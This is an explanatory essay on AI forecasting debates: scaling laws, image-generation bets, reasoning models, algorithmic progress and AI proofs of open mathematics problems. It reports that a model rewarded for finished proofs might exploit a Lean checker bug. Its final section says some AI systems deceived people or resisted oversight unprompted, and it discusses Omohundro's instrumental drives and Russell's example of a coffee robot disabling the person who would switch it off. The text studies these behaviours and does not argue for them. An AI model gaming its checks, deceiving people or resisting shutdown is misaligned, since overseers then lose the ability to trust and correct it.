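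- **Accumulating errors.** In talks in 2023 he supposed that each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000.
- **Too little data.** In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as many bytes through the eyes as the largest language models had read.

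The last argument depends on treating every byte as equally useful, but most of what we see stays the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn a great deal about the world.

Such doubts were common at the time. In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 people who worked on language technology whether larger versions of existing techniques, given the data and computation that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, though on average the respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would. About half thought that some important applications would need explicit representations of the structure of language, a larger share than the respondents had predicted.

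So Marcus held a more common view than many people in the field realised. But the survey statement was so strong that someone could reject it and still expect larger models to keep improving for years.

### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as the model grows. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability is 50% and 2.30 if it is 10%. The model's loss is the average over many tokens.

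Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted their losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because the next word is not always predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of weights, and the third is the loss added by having limited training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

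DeepMind had recently trained a model called Gopher with 280 billion weights. The formula, which came from DeepMind's own researchers, implied that Gopher was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. It also implied that, with the same computation, a model about a quarter of the size trained on over four times as much text would do better. DeepMind trained such a model to check, and called it Chinchilla.

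| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per weight | about 1 | 20 |
| Operations in training (roughly 6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Shrinking the model raises the loss by 0.031, but the extra text lowers it by 0.088. The net drop of 0.057 is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the right token from only 13.6% to 14.4%, but Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher. It also beat a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion weights.

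Later analysts have questioned the formula's constants. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and still found an advantage for Chinchilla over Gopher, though a smaller one.

### Correcting the earlier rule

The companies had been following advice from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which showed that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models get larger. With ten times as much computation, Kaplan's group recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. With a thousand times as much computation, the model would be 166 times as large and the text about six times as long under Kaplan's rule, while both would increase about 32 times under Hoffmann's.

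The main mistake was in the learning rate schedule. Researchers normally lower the learning rate gradually during training so that the weights settle by the end. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every run and measured some of the losses partway through, before the weights had settled. This made short runs look worse than they would have if the schedule had matched their length.

The distortion was greatest at small computing budgets, where a small model trained for longer seemed best. It faded at larger budgets, where the runs were closer to full length, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with the budget than it really does. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million weights, too few to show a slight bend in the trend.

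Hoffmann's formula predicts diminishing returns. Halving the part of the loss caused by limited model size takes nearly eight times as many weights, and halving the part caused by limited data takes about twelve times as many tokens. Supporters of scaling already knew this, but they disagreed with Marcus about whether small reductions in loss would keep bringing useful new abilities, which the formula does not predict.

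*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of about 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. But a company that expects millions of people to use its model may prefer a smaller one trained for much longer, because it costs less to run.

### The image bet as a test of scaling

The 2022 image bet between Alexander and Vitor grew out of the same argument, since Alexander expected scale and ordinary progress to be enough. To win the bet, he needed a program that could draw three of the five scenes.

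Alexander claimed victory prematurely in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, which gives results for four programs. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none of the bet's scenes right, Google's PARTI got two, and Google's Imagen got three. PARTI drew a third correctly on its eleventh try. Imagen did not produce images of people, so Alexander replaced them with robots.

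Surge AI then asked ten of its graders to judge Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the llama, and nobody thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. The table shows later results for the scenes.

| Scene | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | No | No | No | Yes |
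| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama, bell on its tail | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox in lipstick | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Surge's graders decided the first two columns. Alexander marked the third himself, and those marks would have been enough to win. He asked Edwin Chen of Surge to confirm them, got no answer, and let the bet run to its deadline. Gwern approved the final result.

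*Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (Marcus, 2022) criticized the bet as evidence because it used few scenes and allowed ten tries at each, and because Alexander had tested several programs and reported the best. If each of four programs had a 20% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 59% of the time. The terms allowed Alexander to choose the program, but a result obtained this way is weaker evidence of what the programs can do.

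Marcus preferred Winoground, a much larger benchmark in which a program must match pictures with captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The programs its designers tested did little better than guessing, while people scored about 90%. Alexander replied that he had claimed only "some evidence" that scaling was enough, and agreed that Marcus had made useful points about how confident anyone should be after five examples.

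GPT-4o's perfect score in 2025 removed most of the worry about luck, but not the objection that five scenes cannot show general compositionality. Marcus offered Alexander a new bet and predicted that failures of this kind would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, which has not arrived yet. He did not say how many failures would count or how hard someone could look for them, so the prediction will be difficult to score unless someone specifies both first.

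### Did pretraining hit a wall?

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Language models are first pretrained on text, then trained further to make them more useful. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Marcus took the reports as confirmation of what he had written in 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall".

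By then OpenAI had another way to improve its models. In September 2024 it had released o1, its first reasoning model and the predecessor of o3. Training for this kind of model works roughly as follows:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics question or a piece of code.
2. Have it write many different chains of reasoning.
3. Adjust its weights to make the chains that reached the right answer more likely.

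This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. It lets developers train with more computation without making the model larger or using more text from the internet. The finished model can also use more computation on a hard question by reasoning for longer.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the two approaches can be compared. The table takes losses and capability scores from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). It adds a separate score from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. OpenAI measured these losses on its own computer code, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's.

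| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Ho and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and was clearly more capable than GPT-4o, so making the model larger still helped. But o1, which had the same loss as GPT-4o, improved on it by more than GPT-4.5 did. The models rank in the same order on both scales, although the scales probably draw on some of the same benchmarks.

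Ho and colleagues also found that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024, some months before o1 came out. But their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time when they tested it on simulated data that had none.

For two years nobody outside the AI companies could tell whether pretraining itself had stalled. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted AI companies to use this measure to agree on common safety limits. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

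In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. The reports of late 2024 were therefore right that pretraining had slowed down at OpenAI, but they did not show that it had reached a limit. GPT-4.5 was the only larger model that contributed to OpenAI's progress in those years, and its loss did fall.

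The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data, and it changed the way its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern. The loss began to fall faster in 2026, but OpenAI did not publish how much computation each model took, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the recent improvement came from scale and how much from better methods. Raschka, who thinks the data show that pretraining has not levelled off, would like to see the same graph with computation on the horizontal axis.

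### How much came from better algorithms

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two for the whole field. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on the computation F used to train it:

C = k × ln F + b

The number k measures how much extra computation improves capability, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168 on average, comes from families of models that Meta trained with the same methods at different sizes. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To keep capability, C, the same while b rises by that much, the logarithm of computation, ln F, has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. Since e^1.77 is roughly 6, reaching a given capability took about a sixth as much computation each year as the year before.

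The leading models improved by about 0.55 a year in total, so on these figures slightly more than half of that improvement came from better algorithms and data. The rest is what we would expect if training runs used about 4.5 times as much computation each year.

The estimate is very uncertain. It rests on only three families of models, and the yearly saving ranged from nothing to a factor of 50 depending on the family. Other studies disagree because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with the leading ones, and puts the yearly saving at a factor of 16 to 60. An earlier estimate for pretraining alone was a factor of about three.

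"Algorithms" is also a broad label. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also counts Chinchilla as algorithmic progress, because it got more out of the same computation.

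Some improvements cannot be credited to either side. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves 10% of the computation in a small training run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. Hardly anyone would bother with the design if all training runs were small, but scaling up would achieve much less without it.

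Kaplan, who had written the 2020 rule and later co-founded Anthropic, gave the company's view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the figure. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Another user replied that "most" allows for the strongest models to have taken more.

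Ho and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of computation. If those were also too high for other companies' recent models, algorithms contributed even more than Ho's team calculated. But 10²⁶ operations is still about 300 times as many as GPT-3's training took. Kaplan also called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need a lot of it to find better algorithms.

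### Which claims failed

Marcus was wrong to suggest in 2022 that deep learning might already be near diminishing returns. Since then language models have progressed from making mistakes in school arithmetic to solving open problems in mathematics. He was closer to right in doubting that size alone would be enough, because the largest gains of 2024 and 2025 came from a new kind of training, though not from the symbolic system he had recommended. Later in 2022 Marcus wrote that by a "wall" he had mainly meant compositionality. Image programs have improved a great deal at that, but there is no agreed test of whether they have mastered it.

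LeCun's more specific claims also failed. By 2023 language models could say what happens to an object when someone pushes the table under it. His calculation about errors assumed that a model never recovers from a mistake, but reasoning models often notice their mistakes and correct them. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 LeCun still made his broader claim, that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. He has left Meta to build systems that learn from the physical world. This claim is harder to test and remains open because he has not named a task and a date that would prove him wrong.

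The simplest form of the scaling hypothesis, to keep making the same kind of model larger, also did badly. Chinchilla showed that companies had been adding weights when they needed more text, and o1 showed that further training could improve abilities more than a larger model did. Nobody knows whether pretraining alone would eventually have produced the same abilities, because no company kept its methods fixed. For the same reason, the survey statement that 83% of respondents did not endorse may never get a fair test.

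Sutton's lesson has held up better, partly because it is broader. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is the kind of method Sutton recommended, a general one that improves with more computation. Yet he does not consider language models a good example of the lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn by imitating what people have written and not from their own experience. Brooks could also cite Patel and Han's result, because if better data contributed more than better models, much of the human effort had moved into choosing and cleaning the text, as he predicted.

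## Could language models do original mathematics?

Critics often used mathematics to show what language models lacked. A model that only imitates text should fail on problems whose solutions nobody has written down, and for several years models struggled even with familiar ones.

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string together likely sequences of words without understanding them. The same year Alexander Wei, then a doctoral student, guessed that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that only a few years earlier people were mocking the leading models because they could not multiply reliably.

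In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In a problem about how many kiwis a boy had picked, they mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. The researchers suspected that models were copying steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still wrote that "all AI systems show a lack of creativity". It gave a 5% chance that, at that July's International Mathematical Olympiad, a language model would produce a creative solution or solve either of the two problems that are usually hardest. By then, two other people had been waiting more than three years for an Olympiad to settle their bet.

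### The Olympiad bet

The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each, and they have to prove their answers. About 8% of them win gold medals, which usually takes full marks on five of the six problems.

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The system had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits. They bet their credibility rather than money. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%.

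Christiano thought the hardest Olympiad problems, especially those that fit no standard method, were very hard for machines. He put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests at under 4%. He thought a gold medal was more likely because computers could already do many geometry and algebra problems by routine calculation, and one of the four contests might happen to suit them. He admitted he was relying on intuition about a field he had never worked in.

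Yudkowsky gave less of an argument for his estimate. He thought the chance of a gold medal was at least 16%, but wanted to look into the matter before saying how much higher. He believed more broadly that the future is hard to predict, and Christiano agreed that a gold medal would be some evidence for this view. Christiano also wrote that losing the bet might raise his probability of extremely powerful AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

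In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. But AlphaProof only did mathematics, and it had several days to solve the problems.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35, the threshold for gold. Their systems were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits. OpenAI's model reasoned for hours without tools or internet access. The company credited new reinforcement learning methods that worked even where a computer can't easily check the answer. Google's model explored several possible solutions at once and combined them. Google had also trained it further on proofs and given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints.

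Olympiad officials graded Google's answers. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's, and Wei, who by then worked at OpenAI, announced the result. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such scores closely with each other or with students', because more time, hints or the freedom to submit only the best of many attempts can make a contest much easier. His warning was a good reason not to rank the two companies, but both had clearly produced five correct proofs.

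Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Traders on prediction markets had also considered a gold medal unlikely that year. But he was right about the hardest problems. By his rule, the hardest problem was the third in the 2024 contest and the sixth in 2025, and neither company solved either one.

### Why the medal taught so little

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 problems were unusually bad at revealing new abilities. Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team, rates each problem's difficulty.

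| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Solved by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An Olympiad normally has two hard problems, but this one had a single extremely hard problem and no others rated above 25 for difficulty. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 in a similar American contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The five solved problems therefore required no ability that AI systems had not already shown, and the failure on the sixth ruled out only very rapid progress.

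The solutions support this reading. The first problem involves covering a triangle of dots with lines. A person can see that, in a large enough triangle, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that side leaves the same problem on a smaller triangle. The models took paragraphs of algebra to prove this step, which Chen proved in a sentence. For the third problem, they used the approach most people would try first, which happens to work.

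Epoch AI credited the models with reliability because each made no logical errors in five proofs, with only one chance to submit. It had forecast at most a 5% chance that a language model would solve the third problem. One did, but only because the third problem, which is normally hard, was easy this time.

The medal settled the bet but did not show whether language models could be creative. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out, Olympiad problems have known answers, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could do research. But because of the results, mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone started experimenting with them.

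### Open problems

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. AI had helped with other Erdős problems, but many mathematicians thought this one mattered most. A week later, human researchers adapted the counterexample's main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

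In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including one about colouring. Suppose that every two people in a group are joined by a line in one of a fixed number of colours. If the group is large enough, some three people must be joined by lines of a single colour. This takes six people with two colours and 17 with three. OpenAI's model proved that the number of people needed grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours. The mathematician Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he had not necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime.

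Gowers still doubted that language models were better than every human at every aspect of mathematics. He reasoned that if they were, they would have produced far more results, because they work so fast.

A result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, followed in September. A long-standing question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. The new theorem covers the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists this "forced blowup" among theorems that computers have checked down to the basic rules of logic.

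On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of those it tried. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computation.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal for research at this level. The rest included a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had considered that result "complete science fiction".

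Some of the reactions in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) bear on the old claim about creativity. Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found his own work with the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". Mathematicians borrow tricks all the time, and the original part is often seeing where one will work, so the solutions could be original even if the model borrowed this one.

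### The Riemann hypothesis

The number of primes up to n is close to what you would get if each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime. For n = 1,000,000, this method predicts about 78,627 primes, 129 more than the true number of 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 in this example. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives this as the easiest version of the hypothesis to understand.

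On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of computer code, and Alpöge said that versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Few people had expected a proof so soon. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated about a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by 2040.

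The panel was right, but the proof came about 14 years before its deadline. A week before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many of them don't update their forecasts often, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

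### How outsiders checked it in a day

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician or a model states a theorem in Lean and writes a proof in steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on why anyone chose a step, so the kernel can confirm that a proof is correct even if no person has followed it.

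A theorem with Lean code can still be false. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained what people should check first. For example, the code may prove the wrong theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but the obvious way to write it in Lean also allows zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

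The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), posted the day after the announcement, covers four checks:

1. **The statement.** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had carefully examined.
2. **The code.** Dozens of people ran all of Alpöge's code without errors and got the same proof file.
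3. **The match.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
4. **The proof.** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The fourth check addresses possible faults in Lean itself. Earlier in 2026, Lean's developers had found a bug that could have let a false proof through, and a model rewarded for finished proofs might learn to exploit such a bug. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The checkers also worked from a plain data file, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

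Having the statement already in Mathlib helped a great deal. One Lean project needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions to state the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. If any of those definitions contained an error, a flawless proof could prove something other than the conjecture, and people would have to read them all to rule that out.

Lean therefore settled almost immediately whether the proof was correct. Buzzard wrote in an introduction to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, that in 2024 he would probably not have believed what mathematics would be like in 2026. The post describes how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can now check their papers in Lean.

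### Are the models just good at finding counterexamples?

After models began solving open problems, people could still doubt whether they could build the long arguments that a proof requires. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture about infinitely many cases, and a fast machine might be good at finding counterexamples without having that ability.

Gowers rejected this explanation in August, since models had also proved difficult statements. In December djbinder tested it. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked at how people or machines had resolved them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

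Finding a counterexample can involve more than searching through cases. OpenAI's May result also contained an idea, since people could reuse the technique behind it.

According to djbinder, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved in the six months before the count, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, so it doesn't measure what models can do alone. The list ranks problems by how much attention they get, not how hard they are, and the models may have solved the ones that happened to suit them.

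Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann hypothesis largely answers this last objection, because people had named it for decades as the result to watch for. Nobody can say it was picked because it turned out to be easy for machines. But this argument applies to only one problem, and the October model did not fully solve most of the problems it tried.

### Who did the work?

On 22 November, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but objected to people who credited AI alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided Claude for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have produced the proof without him.

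Alpöge's account supports the first part of this. He writes that he and Claude worked, at his direction, on combining two ideas that had succeeded in a much simpler setting, and that he guided them to the right version of the full problem. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he says. One of its suggestions set the length of a chain of mathematical transformations on which the argument depends, and Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. Both the human and the model evidently made important contributions, and nobody has rerun the project without Alpöge to see whether Claude would still have succeeded.

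The October results are better evidence that models can work alone. OpenAI says one AI agent produced almost every one of them from a single prompt, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports. People chose the problems, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the wording helped. Even so, a model that solves an open problem from one prompt has done the mathematics itself. None of these results tests whether a model could choose worthwhile problems and direct its own research for years.

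Marcus also stressed that the Riemann proof relied on Lean, a symbolic system, and on Mathlib, more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over years. This fits his long-standing view that neural networks need symbolic tools. But over half of the October results had no complete Lean proof, which suggests that models can do original mathematics without relying on Lean for every argument.

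Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he described as an amazing use of brute force that did not lead to much else. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model. His stronger argument in the same essay is that hardly any field outside mathematics has an easy and certain way to check answers. He had predicted in 2024 that methods based on such checks would help mathematics more than other subjects.

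Yudkowsky makes almost the same observation as Marcus but reaches a much more alarming conclusion. He expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, and fears that this includes improving AI itself. Marcus's examples of harder-to-check fields are biology, business and robotics. The proof doesn't show whether Marcus or Yudkowsky is right, because both expected these methods to work in mathematics.

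### Proof and understanding

For many mathematicians, the harder question is what a proof is for. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On this view, a proof that nobody can follow leaves most of the mathematician's work undone, even if it is certainly correct.

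Aaronson, a computer scientist, bet on the first day that the Riemann proof would stand. He pointed out that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retracting. But he wrote that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain the ideas and reconstruct them themselves, which would probably take years. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, probably very soon. Marcus had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof.

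The year's results differ widely in how much people can learn from them. Mathematicians were using the idea behind the May counterexample within a week. The Riemann proof appeared without a human-readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Tao places it at the far end of a range from readable proofs to proofs that exist only in Lean. According to the same digest, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. So people who already know that material may be able to follow parts of it.

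Whether the models understand mathematics is harder to settle, because people define understanding differently. If it means being able to find and connect ideas that solve new problems, the best models have it to a considerable degree. If it requires something more, such as conscious insight, a correct proof can't establish whether a model has it.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether to welcome results produced like this. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, objecting that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) replied by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked him to prove his strange identities. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but thought that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them. He saw this as a reason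 to keep human understanding central to mathematics.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accept that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems". They worry that some enthusiasts want to use it to put all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. Avigad and colleagues think a careful version of this project could greatly expand what mathematicians discover, but a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

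## Would AI systems deceive or resist oversight without being built to?

This dispute is partly settled. Some researchers argued that AI systems would not deceive people or resist oversight unless someone built them to. By 2026 several systems had deceived people or resisted oversight without anyone asking them to, but researchers still disagree about why, and about whether stronger systems will do it more.

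### Instincts and goals

The argument that machines might resist people without any instinct to do so predates today's language models. Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. Whatever its goal, a system will usually do better if it stays undamaged and has more resources, so a sufficiently advanced system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers prevent it. People call these instrumental goals because the system pursues them only as a means to something else.

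LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued against such fears in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that intelligence in animals evolved because it helped them survive, so it comes with a survival instinct. AI did not evolve by natural selection, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. They added that even in animals, intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance.

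This does not answer Omohundro, whose argument does not assume that machines have a survival instinct. Readers pointed this out when LeCun shared the article online, and several leading researchers joined the debate. The fullest record is a transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

 The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, replied there with a robot that fetches coffee.

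Suppose the robot's reward is 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 otherwise, and a person will switch the robot off on the way with probability p. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it first presses a button that disables the person, its expected reward is 1. Pressing the button is better whenever p is above zero, even if nobody designed the robot to protect itself.

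LeCun had five replies:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself.
- Nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an objective without safeguards.
- Competent designers would be able to add safeguards later, much as education and laws shape people.
- Any machine is open to physical attack.
- A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

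In the second reply, the designers subtract a penalty c for pressing the button. The robot's expected reward from pressing is then 1 − c, so it presses only if c is smaller than p. A penalty above 1 rules out pressing. Zador similarly objected that people would retaliate. If retaliation has probability r of preventing the coffee delivery, the robot does better by pressing only when r is smaller than p.

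Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. A penalty for pressing one button would not prevent that outcome, and another participant, Richard Mallah, argued that designers would have too many such exceptions to list. Dreyfus had already noted the same difficulty in betting on horses.

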